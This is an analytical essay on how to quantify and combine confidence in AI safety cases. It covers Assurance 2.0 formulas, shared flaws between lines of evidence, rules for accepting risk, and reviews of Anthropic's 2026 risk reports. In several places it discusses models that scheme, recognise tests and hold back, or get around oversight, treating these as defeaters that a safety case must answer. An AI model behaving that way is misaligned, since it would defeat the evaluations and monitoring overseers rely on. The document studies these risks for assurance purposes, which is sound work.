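The company with the new language model has to decide whether its several kinds of evidence together justify a release. It could give each supporting claim a confidence, meaning an assessor's subjective probability that the claim is true, and use these to calculate the confidence in the top claim. The doubt about a claim is one minus the confidence, so 95 per cent confidence leaves 5 per cent doubt.

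Confidence in a claim is separate from any probability that the claim mentions. For example, an assessor can be 90 per cent confident that a model gives dangerous help in fewer than one in a million conversations.

### Multiplying confidence and adding doubts

Suppose the top claim is true if five subclaims are all true, and an assessor is 95 per cent confident in each. If the subclaims are independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent.

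If the assessor doesn't know how the subclaims are related, adding the doubts gives a lower bound on confidence in the top claim. With five subclaims at 95 per cent, the chance that at least one is false can't exceed 5 × 5 = 25 per cent, so confidence in the top claim is at least 75 per cent. That is close to the product rule's 77 per cent, but the gap can be much larger in longer arguments. With 20 subclaims at 95 per cent, the product rule gives 36 per cent and the lower bound is zero.

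Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby used to recommend both rules as part of Assurance 2.0, their method for building and reviewing safety cases. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, December 2025) explains why they no longer recommend either for general use. Under both rules, confidence falls at every level of the argument, so the top claim of a large case always gets a very low figure. The structure of the argument also has little effect on the result. If a developer adds a second independent reason to believe a claim, confidence goes down, because both rules treat the new reason as one more thing that could be false.

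### Four roles for subclaims

The new method assumes that an argument uses several subclaims because together they remove more doubt about the parent claim. The assessor considers all the ways the parent claim could be false, weighted by their probability, and estimates how much of this doubt the subclaims together remove. The table applies the method to three subclaims with confidences of 90, 85 and 80 per cent, where c stands for confidence, d for doubt and w for a share of the risk.

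| Role of the subclaims | Formula | Confidence in the parent claim |
|---|---|---|
| Diverse: each is a separate reason to believe the parent, and they fail independently | 1 − d₁ × d₂ × d₃ | 99.7% |
| Partitioned: each covers a different part of the risk | w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + w₃c₃ | 86.5%, if the parts carry 50, 30 and 20% of the risk |
| Contained: one removes all the doubt that the others remove | The largest of c₁, c₂ and c₃ | 90% |
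| Cumulative: each step builds on the success of the earlier ones | c₁ × P(second, given first) × P(third, given first two) | 76.1%, if the later steps have probabilities of 89 and 95% once the earlier ones succeed |

The product rule would have given 61.2 per cent in every row, and the sum of doubts 55 per cent.

The company's case combines two of these roles. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reviewer is 80 per cent confident that the model lacks the skill to help with a serious cyberattack and, if that is right, 90 per cent confident that it will stay true in real use. These steps are cumulative, so multiplying them gives 72 per cent confidence in this first line of defence. The reviewer is also 85 per cent confident that the safeguards would catch any dangerous help. If the safeguards are a diverse second line, the remaining doubt is 0.28 × 0.15, or about 4 per cent, which leaves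 the reviewer about 96 per cent confident. But if the first line holds only in cases where the safeguards would have worked anyway, it adds nothing, and the contained formula gives 85 per cent, the larger of the two figures. The reviewer's confidence therefore depends heavily on whether the two lines would fail together.

After combining the subclaims, the assessor multiplies the result by their confidence in a side-claim, which states the conditions the step needs. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, testing gives 95 per cent confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and static analysis, which examines code without running it, gives 90 per cent. Combined as diverse evidence, they give 99.5 per cent. If the assessor is only 90 per cent confident in the side-claim that the two are diverse and independent, the result falls to about 89.5 per cent.

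This seems too low, because testing alone gave 95 per cent. If the two methods overlapped completely, the assessor would lose the benefit of the static analysis but still have the tests. Allowing for this gives 0.9 × 99.5 + 0.1 × 95, or about 99 per cent. Multiplying by the confidence in the side-claim is right when the step has no support without that claim, but here it gives too low a figure.

### Whether the evidence discriminates

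A high confidence figure can come mostly from what the assessor believed before seeing the evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend checking how well each piece of evidence discriminates between a true claim and a false one. One way is Good's measure, named after the statistician I. J. Good, which is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio:

log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)]

Here E is the evidence and C is the claim. The measure is zero if the evidence is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, and it grows as the evidence favours the claim more strongly. Because the measure is a logarithm, the scores of independent pieces of evidence can be added. In base 10, a likelihood ratio of 10 scores 1, and two independent pieces of that strength together score 2.

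In an example with invented probabilities, a program is assumed to be 98.5 per cent likely to be correct before anyone tests it, and passing its tests raises that to 99.49 per cent. Most of the confidence therefore comes from the initial assumptions. Passing is weaker evidence than the 99.49 per cent suggests, because a correct program passes 98.53 per cent of the time but a faulty one also passes 33.07 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio is only about 3, and Good's measure is 0.47. Even a program that failed would be 59 per cent likely to be correct.

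The main weakness was the test oracle, the procedure that decides whether each output is right. If the developer starts testing only when the specification is easy to test against, the oracle improves and faulty programs pass 13.33 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio rises to about 7.5, but confidence after a pass rises only from 99.49 to 99.85 per cent. An assessor who looked only at the confidence figures could easily miss how much the test had improved.

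Ignoring this distinction can also lead an assessor to become more confident because of worthless evidence. Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent confident in a claim and then runs two tests that the model would pass whether or not the claim was true. After each test the assessor is still 90 per cent confident. Treating the tests as two diverse lines of evidence, each with 10 per cent doubt, would give 99 per cent. The formula for diverse evidence works only if each figure measures the doubt that the piece of evidence removes by itself.

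Reviewers have tried this kind of check on a real AI safety case, in which Google DeepMind argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend). *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how they asked, for each claim, whether the test results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false, and graded the answers in words. The two reviewers who did this found that it made them examine the evidence from different angles, but that its outputs were "not directly useful".

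### What a shared flaw does

Suppose two lines of evidence each leave 10 per cent doubt. If they fail independently, the combined doubt is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent. If the second always fails when the first does, the doubt stays at 10 per cent.

Most real cases are somewhere in between. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance of a single flaw that would ruin both lines, and that without it they fail independently. The combined doubt is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 6 per cent. A third line with the same weakness would reduce this only to about 5.1 per cent, and no number of further lines could bring it below 5 per cent. Reducing the chance of the shared flaw from 5 to 1 per cent would help much more, leaving about 2 per cent doubt with just the two original lines.

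Several flaws of this kind are likely in AI safety cases:

| Shared flaw | Evidence it would undermine | A way to reduce the dependence |
|---|---|---|
| One model grades all the tests and misjudges the same kind of answer each time | Every score it produced | Have people regrade a random sample |
| The model recognises tests and behaves differently in them | All the behavioural tests | Add evidence from the model's internal activity |
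| All the testers use the same prompting methods | Both the exercises and the specialists' search | Have a second team work without seeing the first team's methods |
| Two monitors read the same misleading reasoning | Both monitors | Show one of them only the model's actions |
| The same managers, under the same commercial pressure, control monitoring and shutdown | Every claim about how the company will respond to an incident | Give an independent body authority over shutdown |

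An assessor will rarely have data to support the 5 per cent figure. Butler and Finelli's objection to separately written aircraft programs also applies here, because confirming that two very reliable safeguards fail independently may take more testing than anyone can do.

*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) offers different rules for combining independent and dependent evidence. It uses subjective logic, which replaces a single confidence figure with belief, disbelief and uncertainty, three numbers that add up to 1. In the usual version, eight favourable results and no unfavourable ones give a belief of 8/(8 + 2), or 0.8, and an uncertainty of 0.2. If two independent sources each report this, the assessor adds the results, and belief rises to 16/18, or about 0.89. If the sources are dependent,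 the assessor averages the results, and belief stays at 0.8.

The three numbers also distinguish ignorance from conflicting evidence. An assessor with no evidence and one with 50 results on each side might both give a probability of 50 per cent, but the uncertainty is 1 for the first and about 0.02 for the second. The assessor still has to decide whether the sources are independent, because independent and dependent sources need different rules for combining them.

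### The chance that the argument is wrong

An entire safety case can depend on a single mistake. If a report concludes that the risk of a catastrophe is one in a million, this is the risk if the report's argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, correct for the chance that it isn't. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

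Suppose the claimed risk is 10⁻⁶, the argument has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, and the risk is 10⁻³ if it is wrong. The total risk is 10⁻⁶ × 0.99 + 10⁻³ × 0.01, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, which is 11 times the claimed risk. Almost all of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong. If the developer refined the analysis until the claimed risk was 10⁻⁹, the total would still be about 10⁻⁵.

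For extreme claims, even a small chance of error matters, and errors are common. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Retraction catches only some serious errors, so the true rate of flawed papers should be higher. Ord and colleagues distinguish three kinds of error: an inadequate background theory, a model that leaves out something important, and a slip in the calculation. For example, the designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, so they predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons when the actual yield was 15.

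The safety argument for a particle accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, shows how a flaw can survive expert review. An influential analysis estimated a risk of less than two in a billion per year that the collider would create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. If each of the roughly 30 steps in the analysis had even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the estimated risk.

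The argument had a gap because it relied partly on the Earth's survival of natural collisions, and people can observe only a planet that has survived, however rare survival is. The collider had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out. Their corrected analysis still found a very low risk.

One objection is that a flawed argument might have overstated the risk instead of understating it. Ord and colleagues reply that when an estimate is already extremely low, almost any other value would be higher. Another objection is that every argument could be wrong, so no safety claim could succeed. They reply that a second, independent argument reduces the problem. If each argument has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in 10,000, and the total risk in the example falls to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶. But if there is a 0.5 per cent chance that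 one flaw undermines both, the total is about 6 × 10⁻⁶.

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend the same formula, which they take from guidance for nuclear plants. For an AI developer, the hardest term to estimate is the risk if the safety case is wrong. Buhl and colleagues' sketch sets a limit of one in ten million per year. If the safety case has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the developer can stay below that limit only if the risk in that event is less than one in 100,000 per year. The developer can't support that figure with the same safety case, so it needs protection that works even if the case is wrong, such as limits on what the model can access.

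### A trial on a cyber safety case

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied the older rules of Assurance 2.0 to a template for arguing that a model cannot help with cyberattacks. Developers cannot test for kinds of attack that nobody has thought of, so part of the template relies on monitoring after release. The researchers examined the claim that the developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. The developer would have one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to shut the model down.

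This small part of the case has seven components that need a confidence figure. With invented figures of between 60 and 90 per cent, the product rule gave about 17 per cent confidence in the claim, and the sum-of-doubts rule gave zero confidence. To reach 95 per cent under either rule, an assessor would need about 99.3 per cent confidence in every component. Barrett and colleagues expect this to be extremely difficult, because one component is a prediction that executives will switch off a profitable product.

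The new formulas don't raise the result. Bloomfield and Rushby re-examined the example and classified the three steps as cumulative, because a developer can't respond to an attack it hasn't detected. If each figure is already conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, multiplying the figures is correct. The result is low because the plan works only if every step does, and the assumed figures are modest.

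Barrett and colleagues tested language models as a panel of estimators to get figures that others could reproduce. They adapted the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and revise. The panel was 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, playing 40 roles such as economist or policy analyst. Polling stopped when the standard deviation of the estimates fell below 10 percentage points, or after five rounds. In calculating the final figure, the researchers gave more weight to panel members whose answers had stayed consistent.

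The researchers first tried the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended in October 2023. The panel gave less extreme probabilities than the human forecasters and was better calibrated on this set. It also tended to be wrong more often when its members disagreed, although this result fell just short of statistical significance.

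The panel then estimated the chance that each of eight defeaters (specific reasons why a claim or its evidence might fail) would prove correct. It gave seven of them between 62 and 73 per cent, including 67 per cent for the defeater that developers have an incentive not to shut a model down. It gave only 19 per cent to the eighth, that a model might scheme and resist the extra training testers use to bring out its skills. Over ten repetitions, the estimates had standard deviations of 4 to 7 percentage points.

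This consistency makes the method reproducible, but it is weak evidence of accuracy. Fifty copies of one model have the same training and the same knowledge gaps, whatever roles they play, so their agreement resembles that of experts who all rely on one argument. The model's training data also ended before the 2025 and 2026 results on evaluation awareness, which are directly relevant to the defeater it rated least likely. Good calibration on general forecasting questions may not carry over to questions about a developer's safeguards, many of which never get a clear answer that could be used to check the panel. A panel of newer models from several companies, working with human experts, would reduce some of these problems.

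### Counterexamples from NASA

Two NASA researchers found that methods for calculating confidence can give absurd results. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) reviewed 12 methods, all older than the Assurance 2.0 formulas. They made small changes to the inventors' examples and found counterexamples to nine of the methods. Two of the other three had no worked example that the researchers could reproduce.

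In one counterexample, a system has 21 hazards, and the evidence that engineers have eliminated one of them is very poor. The good evidence about the other 20 outweighs it, so the method's score for the whole system falls only from 0.80 to 0.77, and the method still accepts the argument.

Another counterexample keeps the same system and evidence but describes 19 of the hazards as a single hazard. The score drops from 0.77 to 0.08, and the method rejects the argument. Someone who wanted approval could therefore get it by dividing the hazards differently.

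A third example is the argument that a system is safe because engineers have eliminated every hazard on a list. The method gives 89.5 per cent confidence that the system is safe if confidence that the list is complete is 85 per cent, and still gives 86.4 per cent if that confidence drops to 0.1 per cent.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method avoids these results because the assessor checks the logic before calculating confidence. The assessor must first accept every subclaim as true and deal with every known objection, so a hazard with very poor evidence would stop the process. The assessor would treat the completeness of the hazard list as a side-claim and multiply the confidence from the other evidence by the confidence in the list. If the other evidence gave 90 per cent, the result would be 76.5 per cent with the original confidence in the list and about 0.1 per cent with the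 very low one.

The answer about the hazard list is convincing. The answer about the poorly supported hazard works for extreme cases but not for moderate ones. If an assessor accepts 20 equally important subclaims, 19 at 99 per cent and one at 70 per cent, the partitioned formula gives about 97.5 per cent, which hides the weak subclaim. A developer should therefore report the lowest figure along with the overall figure.

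Bloomfield and Rushby call the objection about dividing hazards contrived, because partitions usually follow natural divisions in the system. A stronger defence is that each subclaim's weight should match its share of the risk. If two subclaims at 95 and 50 per cent confidence each cover half the risk, the weighted average is 72.5 per cent. Splitting the first into ten subclaims at 95 per cent, each covering 5 per cent of the risk, leaves that average unchanged, but giving all 11 subclaims equal weight would raise it to 90.9 per cent.

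### The dispute over false precision

Graydon and Holloway also object that a number can attract more trust than it deserves. A reader may believe "86 per cent" more readily than "fairly confident", even if nobody knows whether the method used to calculate the figure works. Many practitioners share their doubts. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work on safety cases, of whom 13 viewed quantitative methods negatively and only one viewed them positively.

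Words can mislead too. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, people understood the phrase "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the failure. But they also describe how, before the space shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986, managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk, while engineers had serious concerns about how the shuttle's seals would behave in the cold.

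Bloomfield and Rushby want assessors to use the numbers mainly to compare arguments, find weak points and decide where more work would help most. This seems reasonable, because errors that would make the individual figures useless can leave their ranking unchanged. An assessor can also vary the assumptions and report the range. In the company's case, "between 85 and 96 per cent, depending on whether the safeguards would fail together with the first line" is more informative than "96 per cent", and it shows what the company should investigate next.

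Some safety cases are too immature to produce confidence figures. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) judged this true of their example safety case in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, in which a fictional robotics company wants an AI agent to write its code.

Graydon and Holloway put the burden of proof on people who propose a method for quantifying confidence, and suggest three ways to test one. Different assessors should reach similar figures for the same argument. Different but acceptable arguments for the same system should also give similar figures. And systems with higher confidence figures should have fewer accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby answer the counterexamples but report no such tests of their own method. The third test would require years of accident records, but an AI developer could start on the first two now by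 giving the same evidence to several teams that don't communicate and comparing their arguments and figures.

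## Rules for accepting a claim without proof

A reviewer who is 85 to 96 per cent confident that a new language model is safe to release still has to decide whether that is enough. Safety engineers and AI developers use four main rules to decide. They can set a limit on the risk, require an answer to every known objection, compare the system with something people already accept, or rely on experts who have examined the evidence.

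These rules can lead to different decisions about the same model. Suppose a new model has an estimated one in a million chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the same as a rival's model already on the market, and nobody has answered the objection that the new model may have recognised that it was being tested. The new model passes a rule that compares it with its rival, but fails both the limit of one in ten million in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues and a rule that requires an answer to every objection.

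### A limit on the risk

Aircraft designers aim for at most one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. British safety regulators normally treat the risk from an industrial plant as unacceptable if its yearly chance of killing a given member of the public is above one in 10,000, and as needing little further work if that chance is below one in a million. Between those limits, the plant's owner must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Feakins and colleagues explain that the owner may stop only when the cost of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

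Suppose a new valve would cut the yearly chance of an accident that kills 100 people from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000. Over 30 years it would save 0.27 lives on average. If the owner values each life at £2 million, and a cost is grossly disproportionate only when it exceeds ten times the benefit, the owner must buy the valve at any price up to £5.4 million.

People who favour a numerical limit point out that a regulator can set it before anyone knows which products will meet it. A developer then cannot lower the standard when a valuable model narrowly misses it.

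But testing cannot show that a risk is this small, as Butler and Finelli argued for aircraft software. Aviation regulators instead set rules for how developers build and check the software. Bloomfield and Rushby mention levels A to E of DO-178C, the standard for commercial aircraft software. Level A is for software whose failure could destroy the aircraft, and its developers must meet 71 objectives, compared with 26 at level D. The standard gives no failure rate for software that meets these objectives. Regulators trust the standard largely because aircraft with such software have flown safely for decades.

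Feakins and colleagues see a possible equivalent in the levels that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have defined for dangerous capabilities and the safeguards those capabilities require. These levels are not based on an industry standard and have no comparable record. A developer can report that it has met every requirement of a level, but nobody knows how much risk then remains.

Human extinction poses a further difficulty. Its severity seems infinite, so even a negligible probability of it looks intolerable. Feakins and colleagues suggest that the ALARP principle eases this problem, but it is hard to see how it could do so alone, since no cost is disproportionate to preventing an infinite loss. Someone still has to decide what probability of extinction is tolerable.

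AI safety researchers have discussed a limit of 0.25 per cent on the total existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster) that a company creates over its lifetime. If the company released four models a year for 20 years and divided the allowance equally, each model could carry a risk of about one in 32,000. This limit is lax compared with the one in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, which would allow a single system a one in 500,000 chance, over the same 20 years, of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. The company's lifetime limit is 1,250 times as high, even though the outcome is far worse.

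Even so, the researcher who suggested the figure doubts that companies will produce safety cases that meet it, and puts the chance at less than 20 per cent if, within four years, they build AI that outperforms the best human experts at nearly all intellectual work. A company would have to protect the model's weights from the world's most capable intelligence agencies. It would also have to rule out scheming, but even if all the evidence looked favourable, a chance of about 3 per cent that the model was scheming might remain. If scheming would otherwise lead to disaster, safeguards would have to cut that risk twelvefold. This work could take years, and a company that paused alone would fall behind its competitors. The researcher therefore predicts that companies will carry on without such a safety case, and adds that a company more careful than its rivals perhaps should, because it could use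 its models to reduce the risk from the others.

This is mainly a forecast of what companies will do when they compete, and it does not make a higher risk acceptable. Defenders of a limit can reply that an airline may not fly an uncertified aircraft just because its rivals are ahead. But airlines obey because the rule binds all of them, and no regulator yet holds every AI developer to such a limit.

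### Answering every objection

Bloomfield and Rushby instead make indefeasibility their first requirement, meaning that no credible new information would change the verdict on a safety case. Reviewers look for defeaters, which are reasons a claim or its evidence might fail. The developer must refute each one, or accept it as a residual doubt and show that the risk is negligible. For example, a tool that scans code may produce minor warnings that nobody has resolved. Reviewers then consider how many there are, and how likely and serious the underlying faults could be.

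An indefeasible case can still leave some uncertainty. A sensor may fail by chance, and an assessor may still have some doubt that the evidence is conclusive. For parts of a system that pose less risk, the developer may offer less evidence, but Bloomfield and Rushby still require the argument to be logically sound.

Eliminative argumentation turns this idea into a procedure. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein developed it at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. A claim gains support as the developer eliminates reasons to doubt it, which can be of three kinds:

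- **Rebutting:** a reason to think that the claim is false.
- **Undermining:** a reason to think that the evidence is wrong.
- **Undercutting:** a reason why the claim could be false even if the evidence is right.

The table applies the procedure to the company's capability claim. The evidence for that claim is the failed exercises and the specialists' two-week search. The results in the last column are invented.

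| Defeater | Kind | What the company does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model can help with a stage of an attack that no exercise covers | Rebutting | Lists the stages of past attacks and adds the missing exercises | Answered for known kinds of attack |
| The graders marked successful attacks as failures | Undermining | Has people regrade every failed exercise without seeing the model's own account of it | Answered |
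| The testers prompted the model badly | Undercutting | Asks the specialists to find the skill in altered copies that have it, and they find it in all of them | Answered, if a natural skill is as easy to find as a planted one |
| The model held back because it recognised the tests | Undercutting | Trains a copy on similar exercises and examines the original's internal activity | Open: the training made little difference, but the activity showed signs of recognition |
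| Users will soon have better tools than the testers had | Undercutting | Adds a buffer for a year of expected progress | Answered until progress exceeds the buffer |

Each answer can have its own defeaters. For instance, the people who regrade the exercises may share the original graders' mistaken idea of what a successful attack looks like. The company can stop only when it has refuted every defeater or shown that the remaining doubt is negligible.

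While one serious defeater is open, the company cannot accept the capability claim. Four answers out of five do not amount to 80 per cent support, because a model that held back could have produced almost all of the evidence. The company could look for better evidence about sandbagging. It could also base its decision on the safeguards claim, if the safeguards would work against a model that has the skill.

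A list of defeaters contains only those that somebody has thought of. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, raises this objection to Anthropic's August report, which describes eight ways a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe. If a company has prepared for eight dangers, its answers to those eight are poor evidence of how it would cope with an unexpected one. They would be better evidence if the company had designed its safeguards without those dangers in mind.

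Reviewers can estimate how many defeaters a list leaves out. Suppose two teams search separately. The first finds 20 defeaters, the second finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's defeaters. If it also found half of all defeaters, there are about 30, and the two teams together have missed about five. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate how many fish are in a lake. The calculation assumes that the teams worked independently and that every defeater was equally easy to find. Two teams with similar training will probably miss the same obscure defeaters, so the true number is likely to be higher.

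### When a failed search counts

Mathematicians also gain confidence in a conjecture by looking for reasons to doubt it. They found good answers to several such reasons for the Riemann hypothesis, including the Davenport–Heilbronn function and the close pairs of zeros. Gowers's no-miracle principle is that a conjecture with so much support would be false only if there were a reason for it to be false, so a thorough search that finds no such reason is evidence for the conjecture.

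A failed search counts as evidence only if the search could have succeeded. Researchers spent decades looking for a faster way to solve 3SUM, and their failure turned out to be weak evidence that none existed.

The people searching must also be free to look where they want and publish what they find. Anyone who refutes a famous conjecture can publish the result and will probably become famous for it, but someone reviewing an AI company may have no access to the important records or need the company's permission to publish.

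Let e be the probability that a reviewer would find a serious flaw if there were one, and f the probability that the public would then hear about it. If reviewers never report flaws in sound safety cases, the absence of a reported flaw has a likelihood ratio of 1/(1 − ef) in favor of the case being sound. With e at 0.8 and f at 1, the ratio is 5. If f falls to 0.5, the ratio is only about 1.7 with an equally skilled reviewer.

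### Comparison with a baseline

A developer can avoid estimating the total risk by arguing that its model adds none. The developer would claim that attackers with the model do no better than attackers with a search engine and existing hacking tools. French railway engineers have long used a similar rule, which requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces. Supporters argue that society already tolerates the existing risk and that a change in risk is easier to measure than a tiny absolute risk.

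Measuring even a difference can take a large trial. Suppose 100 people attempt a hacking task with ordinary tools and another 100 attempt it with the same tools and the model. If 20 people in the first group and 25 in the second succeed, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −7 to +17 percentage points. The company could truthfully report no significant difference, although the model might have nearly doubled the success rate. Narrowing the interval to about 2 points either side would take roughly 3,000 people in each group. The company should therefore state the largest difference it would accept and run a trial big enough to rule out anything larger.

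The baseline can also rise. If each new model is 10 per cent riskier than the one before, ten releases multiply the risk by about 2.6, even though each model looks close to its baseline. If several companies sell equally dangerous models, each company can say that withdrawing its model would change little.

One remedy is to keep the baseline fixed, for example at the tools available in a particular year. Another is to report the absolute risk as well. Anthropic does this in its risk reports, its regular public assessments of catastrophic risk. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that Anthropic also considers how large the risk would be if every AI developer had similar models and practices. This prevents a developer from excusing its risk by pointing to its competitors.

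### Expert judgement after review

Experts can weigh evidence that no formula covers, and a company can show them material it will not publish. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it withholds some of its evidence because it could help malicious users or is commercially sensitive. In October the company began giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic also says that evaluators need to understand how tests can go wrong and should hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

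The public then has to trust the experts, because such a review lacks the transferability that Easwaran finds in proofs. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Its judgement therefore mattered most in interpreting this evidence, and outsiders cannot check that judgement.

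METR partly addresses this by listing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers still cannot assess the undisclosed evidence the way cryptographers can assess a published design, but they can see how much they are taking on trust.

METR has also become freer to publish. Anthropic could veto METR's review of the February risk report. It could also veto Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which covers a section of the August report. Anthropic vetoed neither review and redacted nothing. Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight because they worked only from the company's internal version of the report. For the reviews METR published in November, Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that it had done so.

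### What Anthropic's February report relied on

In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. The model had already reached the top of most of the company's autonomy tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

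METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence in the report inadequate. The lowest answer staff could choose in the survey was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent, so it covered estimates of both 1 per cent and 49 per cent. Five people at first gave other answers. Anthropic asked them to clarify, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question. METR warned that following up only the worrying answers could bias the result, and that the survey's wording might lead staff to understate the model's abilities.

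METR also disputed the step from the survey to the conclusion. Even if AI could not fully automate research, it might do all the engineering and run all the experiments while people chose the direction. That could still speed up AI progress dangerously.

METR accepted the conclusion because of evidence from outside the report. Its own tests suggested that the model could not do such research, and after months of public use nobody had credibly reported that it was automating a dangerous field. In March, METR had also agreed that the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for several weeks without a major incident. A record of public use is reasonable evidence about a model already released, but it comes too late to support the decision to release it.

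### The eight claims of August

The argument about misalignment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has eight main claims. It covers the company's models up to 15 July, including Model 2, an internal model somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5. The table shows six of the claims, with Mowshowitz's objections.

| Claim | Stated confidence | Main evidence | Mowshowitz's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
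| Models cannot secretly get around oversight | Strong covert abilities are "unlikely" | Tests of hidden reasoning and disguised actions | A model that recognises tests could hide these abilities |
| No unknown severe misalignment appears across many situations | Such misalignment is "very unlikely" | Analogy with earlier models, deliberately misaligned models, alignment tests | Recognising tests may distort the results more than Anthropic allows |
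| Unknown misalignment in particular situations will do little harm | Expected harm is "low" | Mostly experience | The arguments seem weak, though the claim is probably true |
| Safeguards will limit harm from known or situation-specific misalignment | "Likely" | Monitoring, since a harmful model would probably need many attempts | Anthropic took a long time to notice that its test models had internet access |
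| Safeguards will limit harm from unknown misalignment across many situations | "Somewhat likely" | Partly the claim about covert abilities | Safeguards are unlikely to have limited something nobody detected |
| The list of eight dangers is sufficient | "Sufficient" | Expert judgement | It leaves out harm that a model causes while pursuing other goals |

Anthropic uses words to state how confident it is, and these are hard to combine. Many of the claims also depend on the first one. As Mowshowitz notes, the report concedes that they would fail if models had strong covert abilities. The eight claims are therefore much less independent than they appear when listed separately.

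Anthropic concluded that its claims supported a rating of "very low" for the misalignment risks it had analysed, but chose "low" because its uncertainty had increased. The February rating had been "very low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic also lists reasons why it might be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Bloomfield and Rushby's rule would require the company to answer each reason or show that it is negligible. Raising the rating is better than ignoring these reasons, but it is unclear why Anthropic should raise it by exactly one step.

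The August report also disclosed a failure that no test of a model would have revealed. According to The Next Web, Anthropic had left its bioweapon filters off for contractors for eleven months, and the contractors had 133 million exchanges with its models in that time. A safety case therefore needs evidence that each safeguard is running everywhere it should be, as well as evidence that it performs well in tests.

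Reviewers also disagreed with Anthropic about how close its models were to automating AI research. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as less confident about Model 2 than in earlier reports, because the company's most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. Results on the remaining measures differed. Mowshowitz reports that Model 2 was only about a month's progress ahead on a general index of capability, but scored 62.8 per cent on a measure of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3 per cent for Mythos 5.

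METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found that the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had reworded its threshold for automated research since its previous risk report. Mowshowitz finds the new wording acceptable but expects developers to change a threshold, or find some other way around it, whenever a model that seems harmless crosses it. If they do, the threshold loses the main advantage of a limit set in advance.

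In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's public mission, the power to request outside reviews and to approve the reviewers. Mowshowitz notes that the Trust had not requested one for the August report.

### The critique from safety engineering

Feakins and colleagues argue that AI developers have borrowed the idea of a safety case but neglected most of the established practice behind it. Developers justify safety cases by their success in other industries, but that success is no reason to expect the same result for AI if they leave out the methods those industries used.

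In other industries, engineers begin a safety case during design and update it until the system goes out of use. They list the hazards in a log, try to eliminate each one, and reduce the risk from any that remain. A named risk owner then decides whether to accept the residual risk or reduce it further. Feakins and colleagues apply this process to a model that might help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The developer probably cannot remove all the relevant material from the training data, so it trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and adds safeguards for those the model still answers. Training on human feedback can also make a model more likely to flatter users, and the risk owner has to decide whether to accept that risk too.

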